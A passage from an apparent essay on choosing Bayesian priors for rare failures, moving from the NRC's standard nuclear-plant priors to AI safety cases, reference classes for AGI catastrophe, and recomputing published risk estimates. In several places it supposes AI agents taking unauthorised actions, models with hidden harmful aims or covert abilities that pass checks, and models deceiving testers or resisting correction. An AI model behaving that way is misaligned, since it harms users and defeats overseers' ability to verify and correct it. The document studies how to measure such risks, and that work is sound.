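For groups of eight, the standard prior fell by a factor of more than 60 between the first two versions. Better performance explains only part of such changes. The analysts repeatedly moved the starting date forward to leave out years with many shared failures. In 2003 they also reduced a factor for converting events in small groups into estimates for larger ones, from 0.85 to 0.50, because they considered the old value very conservative. These may all have been good decisions, but they were still judgements, which the analysts made once for all plants.

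Ma and colleagues also found that the official software's built-in table came from the 2005 version of the prior, although the reports from 2007 to 2015 printed the 2007 version. For a group of two, the mean in the software was almost 60% higher than the one in the reports, so someone who followed the reports would have obtained a different answer from an analyst who used the software.

The method for building these priors was also hard to find. Before 2021, the best description was a white paper from 2010. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) gave a fuller public account, revised from a report that had gone only to the NRC. A regulator that sets a standard prior should therefore publish how it built the prior, and analysts should state which version they used with every result.

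Pooled priors of this kind could be useful for AI systems with several layers of safeguards. A developer may have seen too few joint failures to estimate how often a filter and a monitor miss the same attack, but several developers together might have seen enough. They would first need a shared record and a common definition of a miss.

### What a standard prior gains and loses

Treating plants equally prevents a plant with a poor record from being held to a more lenient standard. In the pilot, the NRC instead let each plant use its own past record as the baseline for planned maintenance downtime. At Hope Creek, one of four diesel generators had a baseline of 9.6% of the time out of service, while the other three had between 1.1% and 1.6%. The NRC called the high figure "much too high" and suspected an unusually long outage in the baseline period. Hope Creek's generators failed six times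 between 2000 and 2002, but downtime below the baseline more than cancelled the failures' effect on the index. The generator with the 9.6% baseline accounted for about 95% of the gap between baseline and later downtime.

An operator also can't adjust a standard prior after seeing its own results, the way the owners' group adjusted its FLEX priors. Standard priors take less work to review, because the NRC can examine each one once. All the pilot plants used the same template, so the NRC could rebuild their calculations in a separate spreadsheet and confirm the results.

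The NRC acknowledged, however, that the index took plants much more effort than the indicators it replaced, largely because they had to work out each component's importance. The NRC says that in 2026 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, recommended eliminating the index.

A standard prior also leaves out what a plant's staff know about their own equipment. The NRC compared 2,388 estimates of failure rates at individual plants with the industry average for the same type of failure. The estimates ranged from about a sixtieth of the average to 24 times it, although only 30 were more than five times the average. A plant with unusually good pumps gets no credit for them until the last three years of tests show it. The prior also favours plants with bad pumps, because it pulls their estimates towards the average. For example, three failures in 52 starts is a rate of 5.8%, but the standard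 prior lowers the estimate to 3.3%.

An error in a standard prior affects every plant. The first industry averages for the index were supposed to describe performance in 1995–1997, but came from mostly older data. They predicted about 177 failures at the pilot plants over three years, and the plants had 72. One failure in 52 starts of a turbine-driven feedwater pump would have looked almost normal against the original average of 0.019 failures per start, but looks like a decline in performance against the revised average of 0.009. The old averages could therefore have hidden worsening performance across the whole industry.

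Such an error is also easier to find than one in a private prior, because every plant's record can be used to test the standard prior. The NRC replaced the averages with figures from 1999–2001, which predicted 83.5 failures, only 16% more than occurred. The Nuclear Energy Institute accepted the new averages but wanted the NRC to check them again once the whole industry had supplied three years of data. A regulator could compare predicted and observed failures every year.

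### Three designs for AI

AI regulators could replace each developer's prior with a standard one, ask for results under both, or ask for results under a small agreed set of priors. To compare these options, suppose two developers test similar agents for serious unauthorised actions, and the regulator's limit is 6 such actions per 10,000 tasks. Developer P starts from a Beta(1, 9999) prior and sees none in 1,000 tasks. Developer Q starts from a uniform prior and sees none in 3,000 tasks. The regulator's standard prior is a constrained prior with a mean of 5 per 10,000, and its sceptical prior is Beta(2, 998), with a mean of 20 per 10,000.

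| Prior | P's estimate per 10,000 tasks | Q's estimate per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Standard | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sceptical | 10 | 5 |

If the standard prior replaces the developers' priors, neither developer can look safer by choosing a favourable one. P's agent appears almost four times as safe as Q's under the developers' own priors, but only half as safe under the standard prior, because Q ran three times as many tests. But if P's prior rests on 10,000 carefully monitored tasks by a nearly identical agent, P's agent may be safer, in which case the standard prior ranks the two wrongly.

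The developers can still choose what to count as a test. Suppose only one in five of Q's 3,000 tasks gave its agent any opportunity to take an unauthorised action. Counting only those 600 tasks raises Q's estimate on the standard prior from 1.3 to 3.1, above P's. If a regulator standardised the prior without also defining what counts as a test, the argument would mostly shift from the prior to the number of tests.

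Reporting the standard result beside the developer's own solves the problem of discarded knowledge. Readers can see that P's estimate rises from 0.9 to 2.5 without its private information, and can ask P to justify the difference. The extra calculation takes almost no work. But the regulator must decide in advance which figure counts, or P will quote 0.9 and Q will quote 1.3.

A small agreed set of priors reduces the damage from an error in any one of them. Q's agent meets the limit under all three priors, so a dispute about which is right would not affect the decision. P's agent fails under the sceptical prior and would need about 1,300 more tasks without a failure to pass. The set doesn't protect against a shared error if all its priors rest on the same data. If a system has to pass under every prior, the decision depends only on the least favourable one, so the regulator should choose the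 sceptical prior as carefully as the standard one.

For frequent, recordable failures such as an agent's unauthorised actions, it is probably best to publish the developer's estimate beside the standard one, and to add the sceptical result when a release depends on it. Developers could supply the data for an industry average, much as nuclear plants do. A catastrophe that has never happened has no industry average, so the mean of a standard prior would be a policy choice unless reason alone can single out a prior. Using several agreed priors would show how much the estimate depends on that choice, which readers could mistake for a measurement if they saw only one official number.

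A regulator should pilot whichever design it prefers before any release depends on the result. The NRC's pilot revealed the outdated averages and the oversensitive and unresponsive indicators while the old indicators were still in force.

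## Is there a prior that everyone should accept for a failure that has never happened?

A regulator can defend a standard prior on practical grounds alone, as the NRC did, and a plant's staff can use it without believing it. Calling a prior normative is the stronger claim that every reasonable party ought to accept it. If there were a normative prior for an AI catastrophe, the developer and the critic whose estimates differed by a factor of 10,000 could not both be reasonable.

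### The subjective and objective views

Subjective Bayesians think that the developer and the critic could hold different priors and both be rational. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, de Finetti (1951) described probability as the actual belief of a particular person, and denied that reason determines it uniquely. He required only coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities must not commit them to a set of bets that would lose money whatever happened. Someone who thinks that a catastrophe caused by stolen model weights is more likely than a catastrophe of any kind breaks this rule, but the developer and the critic do not.

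De Finetti expected people's conclusions to converge as they gained experience. Until then, he proposed looking for decision rules that people with conflicting priors could all accept. Conservative Bayesian inference has the same aim.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes took the objective side, arguing in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same prior. He accepted expert judgement if it had a factual basis, such as an engineer's calculations of stress and wear, but objected to the idea that two engineers with the same calculations could reasonably hold different priors.

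The oldest objective rule is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. The probability it gives depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the two possibilities are that a model has hidden harmful aims and that it has none, the rule gives a 50% chance of harmful aims. Splitting harmful aims into pervasive and context-dependent ones makes three possibilities, and the chance of harmful aims rises to 67%.

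Jaynes preferred maximum entropy, which extends indifference to cases where people know some facts. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the rule is to choose the most even distribution that fits the facts. Suppose incidents have a severity of 1, 2 or 3, and people know only that the average is 1.5. Everyone who applies the rule then gets probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%.

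The facts have to be what Jaynes called testable, meaning that someone can check unambiguously whether a proposed prior agrees with them. An average severity of 1.5 is testable, but Anthropic's phrase "relatively unlikely" is not. For a continuous quantity such as a failure probability, maximum entropy also requires a starting distribution that represents complete ignorance. With no facts to add, it returns that same distribution, so it can't determine which distribution represents ignorance.

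### Why ignorance does not fix a prior

A uniform prior on the failure probability, which seems to express ignorance, gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the probability is below 0.0001. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude could instead spread the prior evenly over the logarithm, so that each factor of ten gets the same share. If this prior runs from 1 in 100 million to 1, four of its eight factors of ten lie below 0.0001, so it gives a 50% chance that the probability does too.

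| Prior | Chance that p is below 1 in 10,000, before testing | The same after 1,000 clean tests | Mean after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001 |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 35% | 0.0005 |
| Uniform on the logarithm | 50% | 83% | 0.00009 |

The last estimate matches the one from the developer's Beta(1, 9999) prior, but it isn't based on the 10,000 earlier tests that support that prior. It is low because of the decision to spread belief over eight factors of ten. If the range went down to 1 in a trillion, the estimate would fall to 0.00005.

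De Finetti explained this by distinguishing a uniform prior, which is a definite opinion, from having no opinion. He wrote that not knowing the temperature differs from believing that it is zero degrees, a belief whose meaning also depends on the scale.

Jaynes tried to derive the right prior from a definition of ignorance. He imagined a population whose beliefs conflict so thoroughly that giving everyone one more piece of evidence leaves the spread of opinion unchanged. Only a density proportional to 1/(p(1−p)) has this property. It is so concentrated near 0 and 1 that its total weight is infinite, and updating it gives a usable posterior only after at least one success and one failure.

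If every test has been clean, Haldane's prior leads to practically all the weight being on a failure probability of zero. Jaynes thought this matched the reasoning of a chemist who sees one sample of an unknown compound dissolve in water and expects the rest to dissolve too. In a safety case, it would mean treating a system as practically perfect after one clean test. Jaynes read the uniform prior as the belief of someone who has already seen one success and one failure, and thought it suitable when people know that both can happen.

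### What Jeffreys' rule solves

*An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946), by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives a rule that avoids choosing a scale. The rule makes the prior's density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much the tests can be expected to reveal about a quantity at each of its possible values. For one pass-or-fail test, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1−p)), so the prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5). Applying the rule to the logarithm of p gives the same prior in different units, with the same 0.6% chance that p is below 1 in 10,000.

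The answer still depends on the test plan. If a developer plans to stop at the first failure, the expected number of tests varies with p, which changes the Fisher information and therefore the prior. Suppose one developer plans to run 1,000 tests whatever happens, and another plans to stop at 1,000 tests or the first failure. If both complete 1,000 tests without a failure, the first reports 0.0005 and the second about 0.0004.

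Jeffreys did not always use this rule. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, report that he also used uniform priors for quantities confined to a fixed interval. They also report that his philosophy changed. In 1931, he wrote that a given set of data supports "one and only one probability". By 1955, he thought that if several methods turned out equally good, scientists could choose between them by "international agreement", as they do with units of measurement. When Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing", Jeffreys questioned whether anyone needed a definition.

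Statisticians have not agreed on a prior for failures that nobody has seen. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The 95% upper bound on the risk is 1.8% with a uniform prior and about 1.1% with the Jeffreys prior. As the prior approaches Jaynes's, the bound approaches zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such an analysis can't be called objective. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, found that a prior proposed as "overall objective" was inadequate when some counts were zero, and defended the uniform prior.

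Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what people know. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their probability on a risk above 50%, which no doctor would believe. The old contrast agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. If the prior for the new agent has that mean and a 95% chance that the risk is below five times that rate, the upper bound on the risk after 167 patients without a serious reaction is 0.11%.

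Picking the highest estimate is not neutral either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. A cautiously high estimate of the false-positive rate implied about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while the authors' own prior gave about 5%. The same problem arises when an AI monitor raises its first alarm, because a "cautious" high estimate of its false-alarm rate makes the alarm easier to dismiss.

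### Which past cases count?

Unlike the contrast agent, human extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the full range of human abilities, has no obvious predecessor. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing comparable cases the reference-class problem. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried several reference classes and found that the prior for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were interpreted and combined.

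| Reference class | What it measures | Highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.10% | 0.07% |
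| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and it contains at least one mistake, since an alternative average for AI systems to date is higher than the highest figure in that class.

The row on inventions also depends on a default prior. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5). With this prior, the probability that the next invention causes extinction is about 6% after seven harmless inventions and 0.6% after 81. A uniform prior would roughly double both. Estimating a base rate from history therefore requires choosing a prior and deciding which inventions count as threatening.

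Critics call such exchanges "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. High estimates of extinction risk, for example, depend heavily on what humans have done to other animals. This helps explain a disagreement, but it doesn't establish which class to use.

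Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise since with newer evidence, but later work has addressed related questions. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that estimates from the historical record of humanity's survival are not biased by the fact that nobody would be alive to record an extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and traced much of their disagreement to fundamental differences in worldview.

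### The argument that these probabilities are not canonical

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, turns such differences in worldview into a formal argument. It defines a canonical probability as one that stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact qualifies even though nobody has witnessed one, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. The argument that an AI catastrophe does not qualify has five steps:

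1. A framework determines which explanations are simple to state, and simpler explanations get higher priors.
2. Two reasonable frameworks can differ over whether the dangerous futures or the safe ones are simpler.
3. Both predict the history of AI so far equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and the priors survive.
4. New evidence may not help, because the frameworks can read it in opposite directions. If an AI model finds many unknown software flaws, one side sees capabilities outrunning control and the other sees a warning that will prompt regulation.
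5. The event itself may lack a stable definition. No finite record can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", since humanity might still recover later.

The first two steps can have a large effect. In information theory, every extra bit needed to state an explanation halves its prior. Suppose the dangerous futures carry a 50% risk of catastrophe and the safe ones 0.1%. If the dangerous futures take ten fewer bits to state than the safe ones in one framework, and ten more in another, the overall estimates are about 50% and 0.15%.

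The argument depends mostly on its third step, which the essay assumes more than it demonstrates. Two frameworks that differ on how AI systems acquire aims will probably give at least slightly different predictions of how often models deceive their testers or resist correction. Even weak evidence can add up, since about 44 independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, would cancel a hundredfold difference in prior odds. The fourth step is the better reason to doubt convergence, because the two sides have to agree on which framework each observation supports.

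The fifth step matters less for safety cases, which can define the event more narrowly. For example, an AI model either did or did not cause an event that killed 1,000 people in a given year, even if investigators disagree about which.

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable precursor, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on which way it should move their estimates. If both sides accept that this would raise the risk, and one expects it much sooner, each year without it can shift their estimates.

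### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster who wants to influence policy must therefore justify the probability to a sceptic, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do so.

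The first is to reason from similar past events, but they find no suitable reference class for extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from a trusted theory. Scientists can combine both methods for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts and some physics to estimate how often large ones should occur, but AI has no comparable theory.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the experienced forecasters put it at least 100 times lower, by Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

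Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

That number depends on their assumption that the two forecasters predict different events, nearly all of them fairly common. If both predicted the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 forecasts would be enough. With a floor of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, it would take about 100,000. An AI developer could collect that many forecasts of rare but harmless errors. The results might not show who is good at predicting extinction, though, so the objection about reference classes still applies.

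Narayanan and Kapoor argue against people who use high estimates to justify restricting AI development, and put the burden of proof on them. But in a safety case, the developer has the burden of proof. If nobody can justify a probability of catastrophe to a reasonable sceptic, a developer can't justify one below 0.1% either. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions, so their criticism applies less to a safety case written for a company's board than to one written for a regulator.

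### Deciding without an agreed number

One reply is that a decision implies a number even if no one states it. A company that deploys a model under a 0.1% limit has acted as though the risk is below 0.1%. Hickman (2024), then at the forecasting site Metaculus, similarly argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor's own word "negligible" is also an estimate, and is as ambiguous as Anthropic's "very low".

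Beliefs are also easier to check when they are stated as numbers, as Hickman's main example happens to show. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a certain AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk contributes one in 100,000 by itself, which is ten times their original estimate of the total risk. The beliefs are therefore incoherent, and nobody could have noticed this if they had been stated as "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

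Still, needing a number does not justify any particular one. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics* criticises assigning a "nontrivial" probability to an implausible claim without significant new evidence. The same criticism applies to a developer who assigns a tiny probability to a failure without evidence.

A range may be enough for some decisions. Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 can't show whether a risk is below 0.1%. But if a cheap safeguard halved the risk, it would save about 400,000 lives in expectation even at the bottom of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations of this kind because enormous stakes can justify almost anything, but they favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates, including a negligible one.

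It is better to estimate narrower failures, because they produce data. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* separates "proximate" estimates, such as the observed failure rates of alignment techniques, from the "ultimate" estimate of extinction. It objects to compressing proximate estimates into an ultimate one, because that requires a series of judgements about unprecedented events.

### Where a normative prior is defensible

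For an AI agent's routine errors, it is possible to get close to a prior that everyone should accept. Suppose several developers pool records of 100,000 comparable tasks, in which agents took 20 unauthorised actions in total. The uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior and the log-uniform prior all lead to an estimated rate of about 2 in 10,000. A developer who wants to start from a much lower rate for a similar agent should have to explain what makes its agent different. Jaynes's demand that the same information should lead to the same prior is reasonable here, though people may still disagree about how comparable the tasks are.

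Reason can do less to settle the prior for a failure that nobody has seen but whose parts are familiar. To destroy a company's live data and its backups, an agent must delete something without permission, have access to both copies and escape notice until it is too late. Developers can measure each part, much as astronomers count small asteroids. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a similarly narrow target, the chance that a model produces an output that a detector would flag as catastrophic. The measurements can rule out many priors, but the parts may not be independent, so reasonable people could still have priors that differ several-fold or more.

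Any single prior for human extinction, or for hidden harmful aims that tests cannot reveal, would have to be adopted by convention. A prior of exactly zero is indefensible because no evidence could change it, and so is a prior that contradicts the record of milder failures. The remaining priors still span several orders of magnitude.

Jeffreys' comparison with units of measurement fails here, because the choice of prior can change whether a model is released, while measuring a bridge in yards instead of metres doesn't change its length. If test evidence cuts the odds of danger tenfold, a conventional prior of 1% leads to a probability of 0.1%, and one of 10% leads to about 1.1%. A regulator that picks between these priors is partly deciding how much risk the public should bear, and should defend its choice on that basis.

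## Can a reader recompute the result with a different prior?

Whichever prior a developer or regulator picks, some readers will reject it. They can still use the safety case if it lets them substitute their own. Suppose a developer started with a 10% probability that its model was dangerous and ended at 1%. The odds of danger fell from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, so the evidence favoured safety by 11 to 1. With the same evidence, a reader who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, would end at odds of 1 to 11, or about 8%.

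If the developer had started at 2%, the same published 1% would imply a ratio of only about 2, and the reader would end at 33%. The developer reports 1% in every row below.

| Developer's prior | Implied ratio in favour of safety | Reader who started at 20% | Reader who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 0.25% | 1% |
| 10% | 11 | 2.2% | 8% |
| 2% | 2 | 11% | 33% |
| 1% | 1 | 20% | 50% |

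Without the prior or the ratio, a reader can't tell which row applies and so can't convert the published 1%. Rounding also makes the conversion imprecise. If "1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, a developer's prior of 10% implies a ratio between 7 and 22, and the reader who started at 50% ends between 4% and 12%. Publishing the ratio itself is safer.

### What each kind of estimate needs

For a single hypothesis, such as "this model has hidden harmful aims", the developer should publish the likelihood ratio and say exactly which two hypotheses it compares.

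To recompute a failure rate, readers need the number of failures, the number of tests and the prior's parameters. In the specimen statement, the developer of agent B started from Beta(0.9, 2000.1). If it published only that prior and a final estimate of 0.00038, at least three different test records would be consistent with those figures.

| Test record | Developer's estimate | Estimate from a uniform prior |
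|---|---|---|
| No failures in 367 tests | 0.00038 | 0.0027 |
| 1 failure in 3,000 tests | 0.00038 | 0.0007 |
| 2 failures in 5,631 tests | 0.00038 | 0.0005 |

Publishing the final distribution without the prior is no better. Beta(1, 10999) could come from the prior Beta(1, 9999) and 1,000 clean tests, or from a uniform prior and 10,998 clean tests. The test counts are the most useful thing to publish, because a reader who has them can ignore the developer's prior. Counts for each type of task are better still, because they let readers exclude tasks that gave the system no opportunity to fail.

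Readers need the most detail for a network of events: which events depend on which, how probable each event is given the ones before it, and how the developer combined these probabilities. In the cyberattack argument that Barrett and colleagues studied, multiplying seven confidences of 95% gave about 70%, assuming the doubts were independent. They also used the "sum of doubts" method, which adds the seven doubts of 5% and leaves 65%, the minimum confidence however the doubts are related. If all seven doubts came from one underlying problem, confidence could be as high as 95%. A reader who knows only the seven separate figures can only place the overall confidence between 65% and 95%.

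If a result was simulated, readers also need the code, which the FDA asks drug companies to provide. If the developer publishes the simulated values too, readers may not have to rerun the program. They can reweight each value by how much more or less probable it is under their own prior than under the developer's.

### Leaving the prior to the court

Many forensic scientists already report likelihood ratios without a prior. A scientist who compares a suspect's DNA with a crime-scene sample reports how much more probable the match is if the suspect left the sample than if an unrelated stranger did. The court supplies the prior, because it has heard the other evidence. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended this practice in a 2015 guideline.

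Suppose the likelihood ratio is a million. If ten million other people could have left the sample and there is no other evidence against the suspect, the match raises the probability that the suspect left it to only about 9%. If other evidence has reduced the possible sources to 100 people, the same match raises it to 99.99%.

People often mistake the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis for the probability of the hypothesis itself. In the prosecutor's fallacy, someone hears that a stranger would have a one in a million chance of matching the evidence and concludes that the suspect has a one in a million chance of being innocent. A reader of a safety case makes the same mistake by turning "a dangerous model would pass this test 5% of the time" into "this model has a 5% chance of being dangerous".

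Courts have also resisted this kind of calculation. In the English case *R v Adams*, the defence invited jurors to put numbers on the rest of the evidence and combine them using Bayes' theorem. The Court of Appeal disapproved in 1996, preferring that jurors weigh the evidence by common sense. A regulator's staff could do the calculation more easily than a jury, but they may have no clear prior to put into it.

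The likelihood ratio can be subjective too. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued in 2017 that an expert's likelihood ratio is personal to that expert, and that Bayes' rule gives a juror no reason to adopt it unchanged. Their objection is stronger for AI than for DNA, because laboratories can estimate how common a DNA profile is from large databases, but no developer has a large collection of naturally dangerous models.

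The nearest substitute is a set of models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous. Suppose an assessment catches all 20 of them. The chance of missing the next one is then 1 in 22 with a uniform prior and 1 in 42 with the Jeffreys prior. If safe models always pass, a clean assessment therefore favours safety by 22 to 1 or 42 to 1, depending on a prior that the reader may never see. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require catching about 1,000 deliberately dangerous models with the uniform prior, or 500 with the Jeffreys prior, and would apply only if naturally dangerous models were as easy to catch.

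AI developers should state their prior, unlike forensic experts, who leave it out. A jury hears the rest of the case and can form its own prior, but most readers of a safety case know far less than the developer about how the model was built. They need the developer's prior as a starting point, and the likelihood ratio so they can recompute the result if they disagree with that prior.

### Which prior would change the decision?

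Readers without a firm prior can run the calculation backwards. They fix the conclusion, find the prior it requires, and ask whether that prior is believable. I. J. Good suggested this in 1950, and statisticians now call it reverse-Bayes analysis.

Clymer and colleagues used a 0.1% limit on the probability of catastrophe as an example. Suppose everyone agrees that a dangerous model would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during deployment, and that a safe one would have none. The model then meets the limit if its probability of being dangerous is at most 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If the evidence favours safety by 11 to 1, the prior odds of danger can be at most 11 to 99, a probability of 10%.

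| Ratio in favour of safety | Highest prior probability of danger that meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 11 | 10% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

With a ratio of 11, a developer who starts at 5% and a reviewer who starts at 2% would both approve the model, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. A reader who starts at 50% would put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.8%, eight times the limit, and would ask for more evidence.

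The break-even prior also depends on the other inputs. If a dangerous model had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the highest acceptable prior would fall from 10% to about 2%.

The method also works for failure rates. Suppose a developer has run 1,000 tests without a failure and says it is 95% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. Among priors of the form Beta(1, b), only those with b of about 29,000 or more support the claim. Even the prior with the smallest such b gives the claim a probability of 94.5% before any testing. A reader can then ask what earlier experience could be equivalent to 29,000 tests without a failure, which is easier to judge than the shape of a curve.

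### What defeats recomputation

Redaction can remove most of the evidence a reader needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but not how much it should change their views.

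METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another reader might therefore have drawn a different likelihood ratio from it. An evaluator in this position could publish a range of ratios for the redacted evidence as a whole, which would probably reveal little to competitors. If the range were 2 to 10 in favour of safety, a reader who started with a 50% probability that the system was unsafe would end between 9% and 33%. Even this wide range would be more useful than no estimate.

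Cotra argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views and judge the evaluator's work. Her example is METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. METR did not share its prompts or code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Such a reader could choose a likelihood ratio for the findings but could not rerun METR's analysis.

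Verbal ratings leave even wider ranges. Suppose a report calls a danger "unlikely" before testing and "very unlikely" afterwards. If "unlikely" covers 1% to 20% and "very unlikely" covers 0.01% to 1%, the implied likelihood ratio could be from 1 to 2,500. A reader who started at 50% would end between 0.04% and 50%. Developers who prefer words could define them numerically, as some forensic laboratories do. On one widely used forensic scale, "moderate support" means a ratio between 10 and 100.

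A likelihood ratio can also have a prior hidden inside it. Much of Anthropic's August 2026 argument depends on its models being unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company itself accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose a dangerous model without covert abilities has a 1 in 5 chance of passing each of two independent checks, while one with them always passes both. A safe model always passes too. If the developer thinks that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of having covert abilities, the chance that it passes both checks is

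0.9 × 1/25 + 0.1 = 0.136

so two passes favour safety by about 7 to 1. For a reader who puts the chance of covert abilities at 50%, the ratio is only about 2. That reader can't get from 7 to 2 unless the developer publishes the 10% and the separate ratios for models with and without covert abilities, which here are 1 and 25.

The same example shows how a reader can accidentally count evidence twice. Each check alone favours safety by about 3.6 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives almost 13 to 1, but the correct ratio is 7 to 1 because both checks would miss a model with covert abilities.

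Outright double counting does more damage. Suppose a developer cites a clean assessment as a reason to lower its prior from 10% to 1%, then updates on the same assessment and reports 0.09%. The correct answer is 1%, but counting the assessment twice brings the estimate under a 0.1% limit. A reader can still recover the likelihood ratio of 11 from the 1% and 0.09%, and can safely apply it to a prior that doesn't already include the assessment. But a reader who had already become more confident after hearing that the model passed would repeat the developer's mistake by applying it.

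Recovering the ratio doesn't help if the report counts the same result twice under different headings. If the result's ratio is 11, the report would imply 121, and the reader who started at 50% would end at 0.8% instead of 8%. To correct this, readers need a separate ratio for each piece of evidence and a note of which pieces overlap.

Test counts can hide a similar problem. Suppose a developer writes 50 scenarios, varies the wording of each to make 1,000 tests, and sees no failures. If the tests are independent, a uniform prior gives an estimated failure probability of 0.001. If every version of a scenario always gives the same result, the developer has in effect run only 50 tests, and the estimate is 0.019. A run without failures can't show which assumption is more accurate. Readers could at least calculate both figures if the developer said which tests came from the same scenario.

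If the developer's prior gives zero probability to failure rates above 1 in 1,000, no number of failures can raise the estimate above that rate. Readers who have the test counts can recompute the result from scratch with a prior that allows higher rates. Reweighting the developer's simulated values won't work, because none of them are above 1 in 1,000.

Definitions can also exclude possibilities. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings among the possible causes of sabotage. As thezvi reads it, the August definition of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes, so a reader who worries mainly about careless AI agents has no term to adjust in the August calculation. The February rating of "very low" and the August rating of "low" also can't be treated as a prior and a posterior, because they cover different events.

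### Testing two published estimates

A reader can test a published estimate by changing one input and trying to get a new answer without the developer's help. The table applies this test to Anthropic's August report on misalignment and SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small businesses.

| Change the reader wants to make | Anthropic's misalignment rating | SaferAI's ransomware model |
|---|---|---|
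| Use a different starting probability | Only by inventing the missing numbers | Yes, for the estimates without AI |
| Make one factor twice as large | Doubles one term, with an unknown effect on the total | Doubles expected damage |
| Remove one piece of evidence | No | Mostly no, because experts judged the evidence as a whole |
| Assume that factors are linked | No | Only by changing and rerunning the simulation |

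Anthropic's formula has a separate term for each type of misalignment, which readers can adjust. If a reader thinks unknown pervasive misalignment is ten times as likely as Anthropic does, that term becomes ten times as large. The effect on the total depends on the term's original share, which the report doesn't give. The total would rise by 9% if that share were 1%, but would become about nine times as large if it were 90%.

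The last step, from the argument to the rating, is also hard to reproduce. According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims imply that the risk from the routes it examined is "very low", and the company raised its rating to "low" because of general uncertainty. But thezvi also points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", which would keep the total at "low" anyway. A reader who thinks the extra caution was unnecessary therefore can't see its effect on the total by removing it.

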